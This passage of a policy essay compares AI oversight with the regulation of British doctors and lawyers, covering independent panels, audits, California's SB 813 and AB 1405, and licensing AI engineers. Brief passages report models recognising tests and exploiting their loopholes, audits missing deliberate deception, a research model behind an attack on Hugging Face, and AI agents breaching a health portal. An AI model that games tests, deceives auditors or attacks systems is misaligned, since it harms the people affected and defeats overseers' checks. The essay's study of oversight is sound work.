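In an AI version, investigators would present their case to a panel whose members worked for neither the regulator nor a developer. State law already provides some of this separation, since an attorney general must persuade a court to impose a penalty. The panel would need at least one technical expert, and many of the best-qualified people own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues note that shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. But panels of two lay members and one expert would need only a few experts without shares.

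Developers would object most to the delay, because a model held back for six months until a hearing may be out of date by the time the hearing ends. The doctors' system partly addresses this problem by letting a panel restrict a doctor's work while the case is still open. An AI panel could similarly hold back a release for a few weeks on preliminary evidence.

Cost is a smaller problem. Ministers abolished the separate adjudicator for doctors partly to save money, but an AI regulator with a few cases a year could appoint a panel from a list when it needed one.

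### Boards that outsiders appoint

Elected members of the old GMC tended to feel that they represented the doctors who had voted for them. Replacing elections with appointments ended that. California came close to creating an appointed board for AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a June version of the bill that would have set up a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. Two members would have come from businesses that develop or use AI. The other five would have been an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state's accountancy board and the attorney general.

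The governor would have appointed five of the commission's seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, objected to giving one branch of government so much influence, and the bill's author agreed to let the legislature choose two members. Legislators later removed the commission from the bill.

A board can leave the drafting of technical standards to experts and decide whether the result protects the public. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and all the other fields that use AI. That is a good argument against a board that drafts the standards itself, but a weaker one when experts do the drafting.

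It is harder to make sure the people who appoint the board are independent. The Securities and Exchange Commission pushed out the head of the American audit board in 2025, and outside appointment did not protect her. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the members of a body that oversees AI auditors. This would be slow to negotiate, but sharing appointments within one country, as Encode proposed, is much easier.

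The law would also have to define "lay". The GMC does not count retired doctors as lay members, and an AI board should probably not count anyone who used to work for a developer or who holds shares in one.

### Duties to report

Colleagues often knew about dangerous doctors but took no effective action. Britain has since given employers a formal role in checking doctors through responsible officers. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 also lets workers claim compensation from an employer that punishes them for reporting a danger.

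An AI law could require each developer to name a senior person who must report any serious loss of control to the regulator, even if nobody is hurt. Under such a duty, the regulator might have learned before the attack on Hugging Face about the early signs that OpenAI missed in May 2026, but only if the team that saw them had recognised them as serious.

California has part of such a system. SB 53 lets companies and the public report potential safety incidents to the state, and it gives whistleblowers legal protection (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). But a company's duty to report depends mostly on whether harm has occurred, and an employee who speaks frankly to an outside evaluator such as METR may have less protection than one who goes to the attorney general. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers suggests that protection for such employees matters.

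AI researchers might stop putting their doubts in writing, just as many doctors became afraid to do so after the Bawa-Garba case. An AI law could protect reviews that staff write after an incident, much as the draft GMC Order protects doctors' reflective notes. But it could hardly protect an email in which an engineer warns that a test is unsafe, because an investigator would need that email most. It would be better to let the regulator use the email against the company but not against the engineer.

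### Overseeing the Standards Authority and the auditors

Independent regulators can also perform badly, so Britain has two kinds of meta-regulator to oversee them. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) challenges regulators' weak decisions in court, and the Legal Services Board (LSB) approves regulators' rules and gives them orders.

An overseer like the LSB would suit the Standards Authority for Frontier AI better than one like the PSA. The main risk is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will write a weak standard, or one that shuts out a competitor. An overseer that had to approve the standard could block it. An overseer like the PSA would have little to do, because the reported plan sets out no penalties and there may be few decisions to challenge. Approval can be slow, but the overseer could let minor rule changes take effect at once, as the SEC does with FINRA.

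AI auditors mostly apply standards that others have written, and they are more likely to fail by writing a lenient report on a particular company. An overseer like the PSA could read every report, since a dozen developers with two audits a year each would produce only 24, a tiny fraction of the decisions that the PSA's staff read. With so few reports, the overseer could also pay a second auditor to repeat some of the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. This would probably reveal more than paperwork, which the LSB relied on too much, according to people Lloyd consulted.

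An audit report is an expert's opinion, and no court would hear an appeal against it as the High Court hears appeals about doctors. The overseer of AI auditors would therefore need its own powers to order a new audit or suspend the auditor. The best design would combine the Professional Standards Authority's attention to individual cases with some of the Legal Services Board's power to give orders.

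Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, an "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A significant share of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

The LSB's poor record of overseeing the SRA is a good reason to doubt all this. A government with limited money and few AI experts might do better to put both into one strong regulator, as MPs now suggest for lawyers.

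This argument is strongest for the Standards Authority, since a government that wrote the safety standards itself would not need anyone to supervise an industry body's standards. It is weaker for auditors, because if private firms do the testing, someone has to check the firms, and American accountants have already shown that they can't be trusted to check each other. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study of medicines, finance and climate policy in Britain for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that mature systems have several independent institutions that can hold each other to account.

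### How much an audit can establish

An overseer's powers matter less if the audits are shallow. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. They published their estimates of cost and readiness in January 2026 and called the costs very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | When it might be possible | What it could still miss |
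|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mainly using the model as a customer would | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some access to the model's workings | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Very sophisticated deception |
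| 4, very high | Continuous, with surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The fourth could support an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would assume the other might cheat. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic resembled the second level in some ways, but its staff investigated one question rather than the whole company.

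Cost is a weak objection to the second level, because a $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that American state laws treat as a large developer. Giving the auditor access is a greater concession, because the auditor would see trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would be entitled to assume the worst.

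They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who tested only a developer's main product could truthfully report that it was safe but miss a much more dangerous model in the research department, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Even a thorough audit needs standards to judge against, and existing laws set few because they mostly let each company write its own framework.

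### Regulatory markets

Private regulators could compete to write those standards. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) starts from the premise that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI in detail, and that companies that write their own standards are not accountable to voters. At the time, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic.

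In their system, the government would decide what regulation should achieve, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods could achieve it. Every bank would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write detailed requirements, test the bank's systems automatically and penalise violations. This would give it much more power than an auditor has. If another regulator found a cheaper or more accurate way to catch fraud, banks could switch to it.

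AI companies could also switch to whichever private regulator was most lenient, as bond sellers could with credit-rating agencies before 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by setting the required outcome and making rules for the private regulators. This should work reasonably well for bank fraud, because officials can count the fraudulent transactions and withdraw a regulator's licence if there are too many. It would work much less well for preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Every private regulator would have a perfect record until one failed, so the government would have to judge their methods instead of their results, which requires the expertise it was relying on them to provide.

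A later article by Hadfield and Freedman, *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, applies the idea to "independent verification organizations" that would test developers' claims about particular risks. They argue that only a government can legitimately grant and withdraw the licences, and cite the SEC's supervision of FINRA as a precedent. Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's SB 813.

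### What became of SB 813

Successive drafts of SB 813 reduced an ambitious version of this idea to a modest one. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records those drafts, shows that the 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

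That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer. It would also have made a carelessly issued certificate very valuable, and Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. A bill in Ohio still includes a similar presumption. Britain's section 40 tried to use newspapers' legal costs as a similar incentive.

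Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for designating verifiers by 1 January 2028, and procedures for suspending them for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a voluntary framework.

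SB 813 licenses verifiers, as a regulatory market would, but does not require developers to use them. Developers may still do so to reassure investors or prepare for lawsuits, but the incentive is weakest for those with problems that a verifier could expose.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bill because it would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still being developed. The law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, which reduces this problem. OpenAI supported the bill and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

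### Who accredits the auditors

California tried to answer this question with a second law, AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out its main rules. By 1 January 2029 the state must open a register of AI auditors, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California law. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or punish its own staff for whistleblowing. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors joining a company within a year of auditing it.

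California's register does not have to open until two years after the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors and a year after Illinois's compulsory audits begin. According to the Assembly committee, California had never enacted a law requiring an independent audit of an AI system as of July 2026, though several bills had proposed it. Business groups had opposed such audits partly because no recognised profession existed to carry them out. But few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them, so accreditation probably has to come first.

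The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the state's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford this far more easily than a nonprofit like METR.

Some of the strongest calls for accreditation come from firms that would profit from it. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House accord does not define who may assess a developer or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The head of another audit firm, BABL AI, testified in favour of the California register. Brundage's many co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo Research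 and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which might carry out the audits.

Auditors can be right about accreditation requirements despite their commercial interest. Desai, for example, is right that a firm that helped to design a developer's controls should not assess them. But accreditation limits competition, so auditors should advise on the requirements without controlling them. Brundage and colleagues want organisations that evaluate AI to set up their own accreditation programme. Without the government-approved overseer they also recommend, that programme could fail as the American accountants' peer review system did.

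Accreditation also won't make auditors independent if they rely on a few clients. SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor might still be lenient with a client to get hired again. Standards in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15 per cent, and there may be only a dozen such developers.

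Nonprofits can have a similar problem. METR relied on free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026) adds in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Anthropic suggested in June that governments could pay evaluators directly or arrange a common fund. A common fund would be the simplest solution, because developers would still pay but could not choose which evaluators to reward.

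### A worked example

The following case is an illustration. The company, figures and deadlines are fictional, and no regulator has all these powers over AI.

A developer plans to release a model on 1 June. In its safety framework, which the regulator has approved, the developer promises that the model will refuse at least 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons.

1. **The finding.** In early May an accredited auditor tries 500 such requests, and the model answers 40 of them. A model that met the standard would answer about five. The developer has five days to correct factual errors and complains that the requests were unrealistic. The auditor records the complaint, keeps its conclusion and sends the report to the regulator.
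2. **The temporary hold.** The regulator asks an independent panel to delay the release. The panel needs evidence of a serious risk but not yet proof, and it bars the release for 30 days.
3. **The investigation.** The regulator's staff demand the developer's records and have a second auditor repeat the test, in which the model answers 35 of the 500 requests. An engineer tells them about having reported the same weakness in March. The law protects the engineer from dismissal.
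4. **The decision.** Two lay members and a technical expert, none of whom works for the regulator or owns shares in a developer, hear both sides. They decide that the developer more likely than not knew about the weakness and planned to release the model anyway.
5. **The penalty.** The panel fines the developer $20 million and keeps the model off the market until it passes a new test. The developer can appeal to a court if it thinks the penalty is too harsh.
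6. **The review.** The meta-regulator reads the decision and finds the penalty reasonable. If the panel had only issued a warning, a meta-regulator like the PSA could have asked a court to overturn it. A meta-regulator like the LSB could ask a different question, why the engineer's warning in March never reached the regulator, and order the regulator to improve its reporting system.

The process could still fail if the first auditor missed the weakness, because the second auditor became involved only because the first had found something. The meta-regulator should therefore also repeat some audits that found nothing wrong.

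Under the White House accord, the developer could still release the model on 1 June even if an auditor made the same finding, though it would risk a later fine under California's SB 53.

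## Where the comparison with doctors and lawyers fails

In the worked example, an AI developer faces evidence, a hearing and a penalty, much as a doctor does in Britain. But a doctor is one person among many, with patients who can complain and colleagues who broadly agree on good practice. A frontier developer is a rich company whose models can harm people who have never used them, and experts disagree about how to test those models. Some of these differences make self-regulation a worse idea for AI than it was for medicine, while others make outside regulation harder.

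### A handful of companies

When a tribunal strikes off a lawyer, clients can easily find another because there are so many. Perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models, and American law doesn't require them to hold a licence that a regulator could withdraw. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 proposed licences for the independent organisations that would check developers, not for the developers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*.

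AI companies don't need a licence to operate, so an industry body can't stop one from working. This weakens the case for self-regulation, but it is much less of an objection to imposed oversight, because a legislature can create a licence. There are also few AI companies, which makes inspection easier, and in this respect they are more like nuclear operators than doctors.

The penalty would be harder to use, however. If a regulator suspended a large developer altogether, thousands of businesses would lose a service they rely on, so the developer might reasonably doubt that the regulator would do it. A threat to block one new model is easier to believe, because customers could keep using the old one.

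### Duties to clients

A doctor or lawyer owes a fiduciary duty of loyalty to a particular person. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) describes this duty as applying where one party has expertise that the other lacks and could take advantage of it. The surgeon Ian Paterson broke this duty when he recommended operations that his patients didn't need.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that AI developers have no equivalent of the duty that doctors owe to patients and lawyers owe to clients. Companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders, and the interests of developers, users and the people a system affects may conflict. If a bank uses an AI system to refuse someone a loan, the applicant is not the developer's client and may not know that the bank used AI.

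Mittelstadt found that AI development also had no long professional history to show what a good developer does, no proven methods for turning principles into practice, and few ways to punish developers who ignored those principles. The main professional societies for computing could expel a member, but the member could keep working.

Mittelstadt was mainly criticising statements of ethical principle. Companies, governments and others had published at least 84 of these, many with principles close to those of medical ethics, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. Mittelstadt thought this agreement was shallow, because people who favour "fairness" can want incompatible things. One study found that a computing society's code of ethics had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A review of many such studies found that a code made no discernible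 difference to unethical behaviour unless an organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

Since 2019, governments have partly closed the last gap through the European Union's AI Act and the American state laws. But these laws mostly require a company to assess, reduce and disclose risks, and they don't require it to put anyone else's interests before its own.

AI developers' lack of a duty to clients weakens the case for letting them regulate themselves. They have given the public nothing like the guarantee that the medical profession once gave for every doctor. The case for imposed oversight doesn't depend on such a duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, protects people who live near a power station whether or not they buy its electricity. But an AI regulator would have to find more of its own cases than a medical regulator does. The General Medical Council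 receives thousands of enquiries a year, many from patients, whereas someone harmed by an AI model may not know whom to blame.

Fiduciary duties are also no guarantee of good conduct. The Bristol surgeons owed them to every child they operated on.

### Standards and tests

A panel judging a surgeon can ask other surgeons what they would have done, but software experts agree much less about good practice. According to Lawfare, long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have failed, and there is little evidence that any one approach is obviously safer than another. It is unclear whether AI developers will do better at defining a standard.

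AI also changes faster than medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Agents have since gone well beyond half an hour. The GMC can renew a doctor's licence every five years because a competent doctor usually stays competent. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

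Even a recent test may not predict how a system will behave in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates what a system can do from what it tends to do, and notes that a developer may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions the system has in use. A model that is harmless in a conversation could behave differently once it has access to a company's email and servers. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

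Doctors can behave well for an inspector too, and Shipman could probably have passed revalidation. But he left years of death certificates that somebody could have examined, whereas a new model has no past record to examine.

This weakens the case for imposed oversight, at least when an Act of Parliament sets the detailed rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Self-regulation doesn't avoid this problem, since companies rely on the same tests and have a reason to read ambiguous results favourably. A legislature can reduce the problem by letting the regulator rewrite its own rules, as the draft GMC Order would.

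### Borders and secrets

When the GMC strikes off a doctor, the doctor can no longer practise in Britain, where their patients usually are. But an AI company can train a model in one country and affect people anywhere. According to Gosier's *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (2026), OpenAI's agents reportedly breached an Australian government health portal in September 2026.

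Foreign developers could ignore one country's rules, particularly limits on how quickly capabilities may grow, which weakens the case for national oversight. This is less of a problem for products. The European Union applies its AI Act to any company that offers models in Europe, just as the United States requires foreign drug companies to get approval before selling medicines there. Models with published weights are the hardest to control because anyone can copy them. A voluntary body has the same difficulties abroad.

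State secrets cause a different problem, because an AI regulator could not safely publish how a model had helped its testers design a weapon. The regulator's lay members would need security clearance, and everyone else would have to trust them. This weakens the claim that imposed oversight makes an industry accountable to the public. But under self-regulation the public would have to trust the company selling the model, which is worse.

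### Harm that nobody can correct

The inquiries came too late for the children who died at Bristol and the patients Shipman murdered, but they could still protect later patients. Reform after a scandal works only if the harm is limited enough for a society to learn from it. The harm might not be that limited if someone engineered a pandemic with an AI model's help, or if a model escaped human control. A less speculative example is the theft of a dangerous model's weights, after which the developer cannot get back every copy.

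This difference weakens the case for self-regulation the most. A profession polices its members because their failures hurt its reputation, but after a large enough catastrophe, that incentive comes too late. Oversight that arrives only after a scandal, as it did for doctors, could also come too late.

Drug approval may be a better model, because a regulator judges the product before the public uses it. Such a system would also license the product rather than the company or its staff. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, proposed this kind of system in October.

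Most harm from AI so far has been more like ordinary professional failure. Hugging Face recovered from the July break-in, and OpenAI could change its procedures. Requiring approval before release would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports advance approval for a few severe dangers, and courts and regulators can deal with many of the others afterwards.

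### Licensing AI engineers

Some of these differences exist only because AI engineering is not a profession, and Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants to make it one. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma proposed requiring a licence to build AI, and a longer article in the *Washington University Law Review* (2025) sets out the plan in detail.

Sharma's argument starts with the engineers, who choose the data, train the model and decide how to test it. A later safeguard often can't repair their mistakes. In 2020, for example, developers needed only months to produce hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing and treating COVID-19. Researchers who evaluated the tools found basic errors and judged none ready for use on patients, but some hospitals were already using them.

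Under Sharma's plan, engineers would have to train, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical standards. A tribunal could suspend or revoke the licence of anyone who didn't. People harmed by a system could also sue its engineers for malpractice. The court would apply the "customary care" standard, which compares an engineer's work with what competent colleagues do. An engineer who had followed accepted practice would therefore have a good defence even if the outcome was bad.

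The licence is also supposed to protect engineers from their employers. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean giving negligent care. A licensed engineer could similarly refuse to skip a safety check, and could take the licence to another company. Sharma told Gosier that engineers would be able to dissent without resigning. This would address a real problem if OpenAI's executives did press for faster testing over their staff's concerns. But a company could still dismiss an engineer who refused, so employment law would also have to protect engineers.

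Another difficulty is that large teams build AI systems, and Mittelstadt noted that people can rarely trace a failure to one member. Sharma answers with a case from civil engineering. In 1981, walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part, but the professional society's conduct committee held that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it. An AI engineer who approved a model for release could be responsible in the same way. Such a rule would become more useful as AI takes over routine coding. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, expects that change to make software engineers' training more like that of licensed professions.

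Other supporters propose narrower or more practical versions. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, who works on AI policy, argued in the Law Gazette for regulating people by what they do rather than by job title, as British financial regulation does. Their definition covers anyone who develops AI systems "in the course of business". NSPE, a US society for professional engineers, would apply engineers' licensing standards to people who work on AI that directly affects public safety. Its members already hold such licences and might gain work from the rule. Mittelstadt also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition.

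The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that he could see the appeal of licensing but was not sure it was feasible. American courts have almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the professional standards of doctors and lawyers, according to Tobey in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*.

*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) gives a reason to keep refusing AI developers professional status for now. Choi would reserve that status for work that depends on subjective judgement, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and serves a vital social function. He accepted that AI causes unavoidable harm but doubted that society depended on it yet. In the short term he preferred strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. His doubt about dependence is weaker now that at least 700 million people use leading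 AI systems every week, by Bengio and colleagues' count. Strict liability spares courts from deciding what good practice is, but no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

The plan's most important gap is that Sharma would not require a licence for work in research labs, because those engineers are not building products for the public. Most of the Hugging Face attack came from a research model, so the people who trained and tested it might not have needed licences. Sharma would let the licensing body define AI engineering, so it could draw the boundary differently.

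Licensing individuals can also distract from their employers. Mittelstadt warned that professional codes focus attention on unethical people rather than on unethical organisations and business models. According to OpenAI, the warning signs before the break-in did not reach the right people. Better-qualified engineers would not necessarily have prevented that.

### Whether licensing would bring back self-regulation

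In 2023 Sharma called the plan "self-governance with the force of law" and proposed a licensing body made up of AI engineers, which is close to the arrangement British doctors lost. In the 2026 interview with Gosier, Sharma described a self-regulated association that would set standards, investigate and discipline engineers, and also protect its members. Clementi's main objection to the Law Society was that it both regulated and represented its members.

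One reply, from Sharma's 2025 article, is that a legislature can build in outside oversight from the start. Sharma concedes that American medical boards punish too few bad doctors, and quotes a description of professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". To avoid this, the government would fund the AI licensing board properly, appoint lay members who wanted strict enforcement, and make the disciplinary process more open. It could also give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, a clearer separation than British medical regulation has. The government would also not have to take powers away from an established profession, as British ministers did.

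Sharma suggests, as a safeguard, that the board could have as many non-practising AI engineers as practising ones. This is weaker than it sounds, because a retired engineer is no more an outsider than a retired doctor is. On a board with four practising engineers, four non-practising ones and three lay members, engineers would still hold eight of the eleven seats.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists firmer rules for private bodies that would oversee developers. The law could make staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep people with recent industry experience off the board, and limit the proportion of staff who came from the industry. These rules matter more for AI than for medicine because many of the best-qualified engineers work for a few companies, and a board of engineers might in practice be made up of those companies' employees.

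The 2023 version would largely recreate the self-regulation that doctors and lawyers lost, but a version with a lay majority and separate enforcement would not. Even then, licensing could only supplement the regulation of companies. Turner and Goodman call it "one piece of the puzzle", alongside rules for firms and for the technology, and Sharma also wants regulation and litigation to continue. Licensing would take years to set up and would not bind engineers in China. Sharma doubts that American developers will slow down at all unless competitor countries agree to do the same.

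### Where the comparison holds

AI companies, like the old professions, know things that outsiders don't. According to Sharma's 2025 article, about half as many new AI PhDs went into industry as into universities in 2011, but by 2021 more than twice as many did. Governments cannot match the companies' pay, so a regulator will need some people who used to work for the firms it oversees. Medical regulators also need people from the profession, but doctors no longer control them. The need for expertise is a good reason to consult AI companies, but not to let them control the regulator.

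The reluctance to judge colleagues is weaker in AI, at least in public. Researchers such as Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger have criticised the industry more openly than most doctors criticised medicine, and a company can gain customers when a rival has a scandal. But employees with shares, and evaluators such as METR that depend on developers for access, still have reasons to hold back criticism. People also move between developers and the organisations that check them. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions, so that an auditor isn't assessing a former employer or hoping for a job with the company it audits.

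The conflict of interest is, if anything, sharper for AI companies than it was for lawyers. The Law Society had to weigh the public's interests against those of its members, but no single decision about a solicitor was likely to affect its income much. An AI company deciding whether its new model is safe enough to release may earn billions of dollars if it decides yes. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework", almost the same phrase the vets' college used when it asked for an appointed board.
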